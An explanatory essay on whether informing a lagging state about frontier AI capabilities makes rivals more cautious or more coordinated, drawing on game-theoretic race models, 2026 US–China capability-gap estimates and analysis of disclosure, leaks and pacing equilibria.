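# Does informing lagging states about advanced AI increase caution or coordination?

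## What does it mean to inform a lagging state, and why might it help?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and many people in both governments treat its development as a contest with military and economic stakes. Researchers who study such contests worry that competitors will skimp on safety to go faster. Some ask whether better information would help, and in particular what happens if someone tells the lagging side about the state of the competition.

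Suppose a developer has trained but not released a system that can do much of the developer's own AI research, including choosing and running experiments and writing code for its successor. The developer tells its government about the system. The developer's safety staff say they cannot yet vouch for the next version, which is months away. Judging by the products on sale, a rival government wrongly believes it is half a year behind. The first government's officials must decide whether to correct that belief. If they keep quiet, the rival may carry on as before, or it may hear of the system from a spy and assume the worst. If they tell the rival, it may agree that both sides should slow down, or it may put all its resources into catching up.

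The race leader is the state, or a developer within it, with the most advanced AI capabilities. A lagging state is behind the leader and likely to stay behind unless something changes. The capability gap is how far the lagging state trails the leader in its ability to build advanced AI. A developer's internal capability is what its unreleased systems can do. In the case above, the officials would be revealing internal capability, since the rival can buy and test the released systems. Disclosure means giving a lagging state information about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), whether or not the leader intends to.

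### Four kinds of disclosure

A lagging state can learn that a capability exists, how strong it is, that it is dangerous, or how its makers built it. The word "transparency" is too broad because it covers all four kinds of information, which can have opposite effects on the state's behavior.

The least a rival can learn is that a capability exists, and even that can matter a good deal. Laboratories spend research money without knowing whether an approach will work. News that someone has made it work removes that doubt at no expense to them, even if it doesn't reveal the method. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviewing publication policies for AI laboratories, note that findings can add to catastrophic risk indirectly, by raising hype and worsening race dynamics.

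How a lagging state reacts to learning how strong the leader's system is depends on what it believed before and how far behind it is. If it overestimated the leader, it may have been cutting corners to match capabilities that didn't exist, and it can now slow down. A state that underestimated the leader will be alarmed to find itself further behind than it thought. A small gap encourages a state to try harder to catch up, while a very large one may make the extra effort seem pointless.

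Evidence of danger can affect whether a country thinks the race to advanced AI is worth winning. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can stand in for people on most mental work. Each country chooses, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of acceleration, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Credible evidence of danger could therefore move rivals towards cooperation. However, the model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks from the start, so it describes what follows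 once they share the evidence and believe it, but not how they reach that point.

Another difficulty with warnings is that a dangerous capability is often also a desirable one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A safety official would see that result as a hazard, but a military planner may see it as a reason to buy the model.

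Sharing technical methods, unlike sharing other kinds of information, narrows the gap itself, so much depends on which methods are shared. The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues for publishing alignment methods, which are techniques for getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and for keeping secret whatever makes systems more powerful. When a method does both, the essay proposes removing the details that bear on capability, although this makes the work harder for other researchers to reproduce. Where that fails, it proposes accepting a small leak of capability.

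On this reasoning, a government that wanted a cautious rival would first share safety methods and evidence of danger and say as little as possible about the rest, but the rival would want to know what was left out.

The source of the information also matters. A government can attach an offer or a threat to what it discloses, though its rival will wonder about its motives. A developer has a product to sell and speaks mainly to customers and investors, though foreign governments also pay attention. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported results that put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading US models, while CAISI (2026) tested the same model and put it about eight months behind. An outside evaluator has less at stake, and CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, but it is part of the US government, and readers in Beijing will take that into account.

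Material from a spy or a leaker is easier to believe because it wasn't meant to be shared, but the race leader may not know that its rival has it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until states build coordination on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the risks and knows that the other does too. A stolen file cannot create that common knowledge, and a leader unaware of the theft has no reason to change course.

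### Why telling a rival might help, and why it might not

People who favour disclosure hope it will lead to caution and coordination. A state shows caution when it gives up speed or advantage to lower the risk of a disaster. Rivals coordinate when each restrains itself because it expects the other to do the same, with or without a formal agreement.

A race leader can be cautious alone, but only up to a point. Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, has written about "pacing", which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can match. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei says that if the US slows down by more than its lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Coordination would loosen this limit, because slowing down alone uses up the lead, while a leader whose rival also slows down keeps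 its lead for longer.

Researchers disagree about whether ignorance is the main problem. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. If Brundage is right, a well-informed race can still end badly. The collection's editors add that competitive pressure may make transparency less likely, which is a serious problem for Kreps's proposal.

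It may seem odd that news given to the lagging state should alter what the race leader does. There are four ways it could:

- When both sides know the gap, each can work out how much a given amount of safety work costs in lost chances of winning, and this cost may turn out higher or lower than it seemed.
- When rivals can see each other's progress, each can answer restraint with restraint and a sprint with a sprint, so that holding back earns something.
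- A lagging state that knows what it is missing can bargain, giving up the race in return for a share of the technology, as in a model by Stafford and Trager (2022).
- A lagging state that knows what is coming can threaten to sabotage or attack the leader's projects unless the leader slows down.

Only the first of these is mainly about the gap itself. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* studies it by solving one model of a race under three conditions, with capabilities unknown, private to each competitor, or public. For the others, besides knowing the size of the gap, the lagging state must be able to monitor the leader, have something to trade, or be able to do damage.

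The opposing worry is that informing a lagging state will start a race. Abraham and colleagues describe a loop in which each competitor's decision to accelerate pushes the others to do the same, so that even those who would prefer to be careful feel they have to rush. A lagging state may also attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and that fear of a rival about to gain a disarming advantage could prompt a preventive attack even if the advantage is imaginary. His remedies include reassurance, and transparency is one form of it. Disclosure could therefore provoke an attack or prevent one, depending on what it leads the other side to expect.

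How bad a sprint would be depends partly on what the lagging state has in reserve. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its abundant electricity cannot make up for it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. A state that already uses every chip it can get cannot easily double its effort when it hears bad news. But a chip shortage does much less to limit how recklessly it acts, since it can still drop its safety tests or steal what it cannot build.

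Hostility between rivals also matters. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, provided that the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* contrasts this with the case of highly adversarial rivals.

### How far behind the followers appear to be

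Published estimates of how far China lags behind the United States in AI in 2026 range from about two months to about nine, and much of the spread comes from what people compare. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. This is a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States, because most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models.

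Epoch found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. The average gap on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

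CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from nine benchmarks in five fields, and the gap depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but on a private software test built by CAISI, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests than other developers do. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose poorer service may inflate the measured gap.

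AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's model matched one released five months before. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities, and it does not take the result as a sign that open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

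Beliefs about the gap change faster than measurements of it. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and that this lead might have collapsed. The model had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad public ranking of text models. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Both reports can be accurate because they concern different skills, but a government that saw only one would have formed a very different view of the race depending on which it was.

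Later estimates of the lag are a little higher than Epoch's four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks in October. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports in late November that the lag may reach nine months, as export controls start to hurt and US firms crack down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, instead puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the other estimates, because Epoch's 8-point gap was only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score and corresponded to a lag of four months. Six or seven months is a fair central estimate for late 2026,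 though the actual lag could be considerably shorter or longer.

Better data on relative AI capabilities may not reassure anyone. Qian observes that evaluations showed Chinese models behind for a year while people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or winning. Qian also observes that none of those who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down could say how big it should be. This evidence concerns the leading state, and it is an open question whether officials in a lagging state react more calmly to such figures.

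All of these estimates cover only models that evaluators could access. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure may be too low because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include a Google DeepMind system for mathematics that is marked as unreleased and has no score.

Timing alone can separate the two gaps. Developers finish a model, hold it for a while and then release it, and the published lag runs from release to release. To get the internal lag, one has to add the time the leader held its model back and subtract the time the follower held back its own:

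internal lag = published lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the published lag is six months. If the leader held its model for four months before releasing it and the follower held its own for one, the internal lag is nine months. The internal lag can also be shorter than the published one, since a lagging state may be running a secret project. The two lags are equal when both delays are the same, but outsiders seldom know either delay.

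Distillation is another reason the gaps may differ. A follower can train on the outputs of a publicly sold model, which helps it keep pace with released systems, but it can't do this with a model that stays inside the company. And if the internal model speeds up its maker's research, as in the case of the officials and their rival, the leader may be pulling further ahead while the published lag stays at six months.

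## Do rivals take fewer risks when they know the gap between them?

A lagging state that learned the true internal lag would know how far behind it was. In the simplest race models, two rivals who know the gap act more safely if it is wide and more recklessly if it is narrow. How wide it must be for them to act more safely depends on how hostile they are and how often luck lets the weaker one win. A later model, in which states can wait and learn, sometimes gives the opposite result.

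### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that several later papers extend. Each team has a capability x, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance builds the AI first. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.6 therefore runs a 40% risk of disaster.

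A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η is enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. At η = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. At η = 0.9 a rival's safe win is worth only 0.1 to a team, so the team will accept a lot of danger to prevent it.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. A team that drops all its precautions gains 1 in performance, so when μ is high, differences in capability usually matter more than differences in recklessness.

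In this race the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider two states and add luck. Their article is the published version of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If k is a state's performance, x − s, then:

probability that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

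The parameter m measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m goes to infinity, luck disappears and the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues studied. The draft suggests that a race to advanced AI would be more decisive if progress came from running known algorithms with more computing power, and less decisive if researchers did not know which algorithms would work.

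Both papers compare no information (a state does not know even its own capability), private information (it knows only its own) and public information (it knows its own and its rival's).

Rivals take the fewest risks when they have no information, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to think that cutting corners will help it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Governments can't return to that condition by keeping quiet, since each already knows something about its own laboratories. Disclosure can make this private information public.

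### Two rivals who can see each other

In a fully decisive race between two states with private information, each state chooses a safety level of x / (1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, where x is its capability. More capable states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. With η = 0.9, a state with capability 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.63, and a state with capability 0.3 chooses 0.16.

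When both capabilities are public, the states look at the gap between them, Δ (delta), instead. As m goes to infinity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

laggard's safety = (1 − η) × min(1, Δ/η)

The laggard can overtake by dropping more precautions, but it would then win with a more dangerous system. It stops dropping them when its safety falls to (1 − η) times the leader's, because at that point winning is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it slows down until its performance only just matches the laggard's. Its safety is then Δ plus the laggard's safety, and solving the two conditions together gives a leader's safety of Δ/η.

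With η = 0.9, the results are:

| Gap (Δ) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 44% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0.10 | 0% |

The laggard remains reckless even when it is hopelessly behind, never choosing a safety level above 0.10. The race becomes safe at wide gaps because the leader no longer has to worry about being caught. This version of the model gives little support to the hope that learning how far behind it is will make the lagging state itself more careful.

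A gap of 1 is a lead just long enough to cover the delay from making the next system completely safe. If that would take a year of extra work, a lead of six months is a gap of 0.5, and the leader accepts a little over half of the delay that full safety would require. If it would take five years, the same lead is a gap of only 0.1. Nobody knows how long it would take, so we could not tell which row of the table applies even if we measured the lag in months perfectly.

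When a leader with a capability of 1.2 and its rival learn each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety from 0.63 to 0.11 if the rival's capability is 1.1, but raises it to 1 if the rival's capability is 0.3. Publicity makes the leader safer when the laggard has less than 1 / (1 + η) of the leader's capability, or about 53% at η = 0.9. At η = 0.5, when the rivals are less hostile, this threshold rises to 67%, so publicity helps in more cases.

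To compare the information conditions overall, one has to average across all the pairs of states that might face each other. With η = 0.9 and a fully decisive race, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

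Public information does worse than private information as μ rises because the risk of disaster falls more slowly. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and because the stronger state always wins, both states must then be weak. The chance of that falls as 1/μ². With public information, the states only have to be close in capability, and the chance of that falls roughly as 1/μ. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". They also found that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low.

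### How luck changes the result

Luck affects rivals' caution most when they know they are close in capability. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2 / (mη), up to a maximum of 1, where a lower m means that luck matters more. With η = 0.9, that level is 0.11 at m = 20, 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.44 at m = 5. Below about m = 2.2, both choose complete safety. Cutting corners always reduces safety, and when the race depends mostly on luck, it barely improves a state's chance of winning.

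States with private information react more slowly to a fall in decisiveness. The typical winner is well ahead of the loser, so a little more luck hardly changes its chance of winning and gives it little reason to change its plans. As decisiveness falls, risk therefore drops faster with public information than with private, and public information can end up safer.

In the published example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above it. That threshold is specific to the example. Even there, the risk under public information declines slightly once m passes 20, and as the table above shows, the risks under the two conditions are practically equal in the limit. So the claim that publicity is dangerous in highly decisive races also requires μ to be large enough, and nobody has measured m or μ for AI.

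Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They illustrate this with the Cold War missile and space races. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can itself raise the risk if it leads states to overestimate what they will gain by cutting corners.

That warning applies to disclosure too. In the model, states learn about the gap while decisiveness stays the same. But a lagging state that finds out a rival has an AI system that can do research learns both how far behind it is and that the rival's approach works. If everyone then pursues that approach, the race may become more decisive, which could make an otherwise harmless disclosure dangerous.

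Newer models also treat luck as a matter of degree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula for the chance of winning, with a measure of technological uncertainty that works like the inverse of decisiveness. It assumes a safety level of 0.85 for a country that races, far above the levels that the most hostile and decisive cases produce. The models are therefore a better guide to what raises or lowers the risk than to how large it is.

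### When the wider gap is the dangerous one

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, each state's knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in each period the state has some chance of moving up one. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level the technology is completely safe. Both states always know each other's level, so the model cannot compare informed states with uninformed ones, but it can show how informed states behave when they are tied and when one is behind.

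Stafford and colleagues find that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. A laggard at the first level has only one version to deploy, which it barely understands. If it catches up, it will know enough to deploy the same capability with much less risk. But a hostile laggard will not wait to catch up if it thinks it has a decent chance of winning with its crude version. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

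Whether a tie or a gap is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the cruder version settles the race in a given attempt. In one example, deploying the cruder version, which is at the edge of a state's knowledge, has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and deploying a better-understood one has a 1% chance. If the product is 0.02 or less, both states wait and there is no risk. Above 0.02, a tie is more dangerous until the product reaches a threshold somewhere between 0.02 and 0.15, beyond which a gap is more dangerous.

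This seems to contradict the formulas for the fully decisive race, where a wide gap makes the race safer. The results differ because a laggard has no chance of winning from behind in that race, but can win with an inferior system in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Which model fits AI better depends on what an inferior system can do. If only the most advanced system brings a lasting advantage, news of a wide gap should lead rivals to take fewer risks. But if a state could seriously damage its rival with a system half a year old, the same news could make it use that system early. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten tries while well behind the best US models, so the second possibility deserves some weight, at least for cyberattacks.

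The two approaches agree that the race is comparatively safe when the laggard is too weak to have any real chance, because it either gives up or makes no difference. The harder cases are laggards that are behind but still have a real chance, and most estimates of China's position in 2026 put it in this group.

In the same model, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold off. Above 20%, the leader can also hold off while it is ahead, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. If states believed the risk was 15% when it was 21%, credible evidence of the true figure could make them much more careful.

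But this restraint is not guaranteed. The model often has several equilibria (sets of choices that neither side wants to change on its own), and Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk. In the middle range of their calculations, a state refrains only if it expects its rival to refrain. A private warning to one side would not be enough to create that expectation.

Sharing safety methods can have the opposite effect to a warning. If a shared technique cuts the risk per attempt from 21% to 15%, states may start deploying a system they would otherwise have left alone, and the total risk can go up. The danger is greatest when the improvement is modest and the rivals are not very hostile. Bitter rivals may already be willing to deploy the system, in which case any safety improvement helps. This complicates the advice to share safety methods first, though a large enough improvement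 lowers the risk in every case.

### News that success is possible

A lagging state may also decide whether to stay in the race. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study two competitors who must complete two stages to win a prize. Neither knows whether the first stage is possible. Effort costs money, and breakthroughs arrive at random. The contest organiser can see who has made progress and decides when to announce it.

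An announcement that someone has finished the first stage encourages the competitor who is behind, because it shows that the stage is possible, but it also discourages that competitor, because it shows that a rival is ahead. Bimpikis and colleagues call these the encouragement effect and the competition effect.

News of a rival's success can greatly encourage a competitor. Suppose the competitor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the stage is possible, and works at full effort for as long as a breakthrough would take on average. If it has no breakthrough in that time, it should lower its estimate to about 27%, and it may be close to giving up. If its rival then announces success, its estimate rises to 100%. But if the competitor already knew the stage was possible, it learns from the announcement only that it is losing.

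Competitors who know that the goal is possible also become discouraged when they hear nothing, because they gradually conclude that someone else must have made progress. To get as much effort as possible, the organiser sometimes does best by releasing news after a delay.

A government that wanted its rival to slow down would keep quiet about a breakthrough the rival thought impossible, and reveal its lead only once the rival was sure the breakthrough could be achieved. This suggests that, for AI systems that automate research, revealing that a working system exists is riskier than revealing the size of the lead. But rivals may already know that such systems exist, since several companies now publish measurements of how much research their systems do.

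Secrecy about what a technology is worth can also encourage effort. *Fighting for Lemons* analyses contests with several rounds in which each competitor has its own estimate of the prize's value. A competitor that loses a round has reason to believe its rival thinks the prize is valuable, which partly offsets the discouragement of falling behind. As a result, total incentives to compete are higher when information is private than when it is public. A lagging state that sees its rival spending heavily on AI, without knowing why, may likewise infer that the rival thinks AI is valuable.

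These contests are about effort, not safety. Discouraging a laggard may improve safety if the laggard leaves the race, but one that continues with less effort could still be careless.

### Disclosure that reaches only one side

In the models with three information conditions, either both rivals know the gap or neither does, but real disclosure is often lopsided. The leader may not know about a theft, or it may reveal its own capability while knowing little about its rival's secret projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying and voluntary disclosure to future work.

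Their formulas do allow a rough check of the spying case. Take a fully decisive race with η = 0.9 and a leader whose capability is 1.2. The unsuspecting leader keeps its safety at 0.63, which leaves it with a performance of 0.57. The informed laggard now knows exactly how many corners it must cut to beat that. The risks of disaster come out as follows:

| Laggard's capability | Neither knows the other's | Only the laggard knows | Both know |
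|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 37% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 37% | 0% |

When the rival is close behind, a secret leak is much less dangerous than open disclosure, because the leader doesn't rush in response. When the rival is moderately far behind, the leak is far worse. The laggard drops almost all its precautions and wins, whereas a leader that knew about the leak would have sped up just enough to stay ahead. When the rival is very weak, a leak changes nothing, but open disclosure makes the race safe. This calculation is simplified, and a real leader would suspect some spying. Still, it shows that results for public information should not be applied to stolen information, even when the lagging state learns the same facts.

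Deliberate disclosure by the leader is harder to analyse. If the leader already knows its rival's capability, disclosing its own creates a situation close to the one where capabilities are public. Otherwise, the leader cannot work out the gap, and the formula for its safety no longer applies. The models also assume that whatever states learn is true, so they leave out any doubts about the leader's motives.

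### Which results hold up

Another limitation is that the models with three information conditions hold capability fixed, so a lagging state can respond to bad news by skimping on safety but not by spending more. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to raise their budgets very much. For a state short of chips, this seems reasonable over months but not over several years. Dynamic models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where rivals see internal capabilities only after a delay, drop the assumption.

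Safety work also always slows developers down in these models, except when the technology is fully mastered in Stafford and colleagues' model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this slowdown as a condition: if alignment work slows the growth of capability, competition pushes every country below the level of safety that would be best for all. Some safety work also makes a system more useful, and a developer would do that work however close its rivals were. Knowing the gap would then affect only the precautions that slow a developer down, and the 89% risk in the closest race is probably far too high as a prediction.

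In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also test a version in which the loser's safety counts for up to half of the total. This is more realistic for AI, since the losing state would be running powerful systems too. The risk rises in all three information conditions, because losers tend to be more reckless and because each state has less reason to be careful when its own caution protects it less. The laggard's safety level of 0.10 or lower then becomes a danger in itself, so a wide gap is less reassuring than in the basic model.

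The models do not support a general rule that knowing the gap makes rivals either careful or reckless. The finding that a narrow gap is dangerous depends on the race being decisive, and it can reverse if the laggard could win with a cruder system. A safer claim is that informing the lagging state of the gap helps when that state has no realistic chance of winning and the leader knows that the lagging state knows this.

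The findings about enmity and danger are more robust. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues, greater enmity never lowers the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that safety does not fall when the average harm from a disaster rises, whatever the rivals know about each other. Convincing both sides that a disaster would be worse than they thought is therefore a safer choice than telling them who is ahead.

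States may also be able to reduce the effect of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the original model a promise by firms to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms consider the way that money is used 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 0.9 then has the same effect as enmity of 0.56 without the promise, and at a gap of 0.5 the leader's safety rises from 0.56 to 0.89. Bova and colleagues found that firms would seldom want to withdraw from the promise after learning each other's capabilities. A government that plans to reveal a narrow lead would benefit from having a similar arrangement in place first, although states would find it harder than firms to make the promise binding.

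## Can visible progress let rivals slow down together?

In most of the models above, rivals choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. Real development takes years, so a government that slows down this year can speed up next year if its rival has not followed. A rival that understands this has a reason to slow down too, but it can only respond to restraint that it can see.

### Racing against a moving safety threshold

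The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this kind of race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. At g = 0.5, it rises half as fast as a racing firm advances. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. In this model, pacing means staying exactly at the threshold as it rises.

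A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms slow from full speed to speed g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because it loses some of its own progress but also suffers less from its rival's. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α. The firms weigh these costs against the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike. Since the hazard may grow as a firm moves further above the threshold, the model uses an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing exactly as unattractive. There are three regions:

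- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays better than pacing even if the rival would cooperate, so two firms level with each other on the threshold will not pace for good.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a leader on the threshold would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

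Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 20% a year, and g is 0.5. The two boundaries are then annual disaster risks of about 10% and 18%. If faster safety work raised g to 0.9, they would fall to about 2% and 4%. Faster safety research makes pacing possible at much lower levels of danger because the firms have less to give up.

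In the middle region, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm on the threshold has a small lead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to it, measured against its current profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.340. The same formulas give 0.370 if the rival also slows down once the firms are level. So the leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up.

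### The follower keeps racing

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits, either by pausing or by keeping to the threshold. Both hold back only once they are level. A leader already above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses, and one far above it may never pause. The follower has a strategic reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait if it expects a longer wait.

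If the leader stops completely, a follower that is behind by six months of full-speed progress catches up in six months. If the leader continues at half speed (g = 0.5), catching up takes a year.

A race leader has to give up its whole lead to get cooperation, which is a hard bargain. The lagging state's behaviour is also difficult to interpret. If it learns that it is behind and starts to sprint, it may be trying to win, or it may be catching up before it cooperates, as the follower does in a pacing equilibrium. The leader cannot tell which until the two are level, when it no longer has a lead to rely on.

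A lead may last longer than these figures suggest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that progresses partly by copying the leader. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress this way. When the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from a published scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how long China would need.

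### From firms to states

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models profit-maximising firms and suggests only in a footnote that its results might apply to the United States and China. States should find pacing easier in one respect, because the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, whereas a government would presumably also count its citizens' lives. But profits in the model rise smoothly with a firm's lead, and many officials think that a lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage. If they are right, states would gain more from cheating than the model implies.

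A state also has several developers of its own to restrain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months when they race each other, and would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also cites a static model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A government that wants a rival government to believe it is slowing down therefore has to show that it has slowed all its leading developers.

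Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. But actual releases come late, leave out private research, and help foreign rivals. For states, the equivalent would be sharing technical methods as soon as they discovered them, which is far more than letting rivals see how fast they are progressing.

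Abraham and colleagues model countries directly and find a similar division between races that can and cannot support cooperation. Let A be the value of developing AGI first and B the value of coming second. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one still has a chance x, below 50%, of being first. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost c on both, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates alone improves its expected payoff, before counting the risk, by:

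(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the gain from accelerating alone is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is less than c, the race is a coordination game, in which each country prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it, though both accelerating is still an equilibrium. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 12. Evidence that raised both countries' estimate of c from 10 to 15 would turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

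The countries would still need to know that they shared this estimate. A state that privately concludes that c is 15, but thinks its rival still puts it at 10, expects the rival to accelerate and so accelerates too. This problem doesn't arise in the model because it assumes shared estimates, but Abraham and colleagues argue that real rivals would also have to verify each other's commitments.

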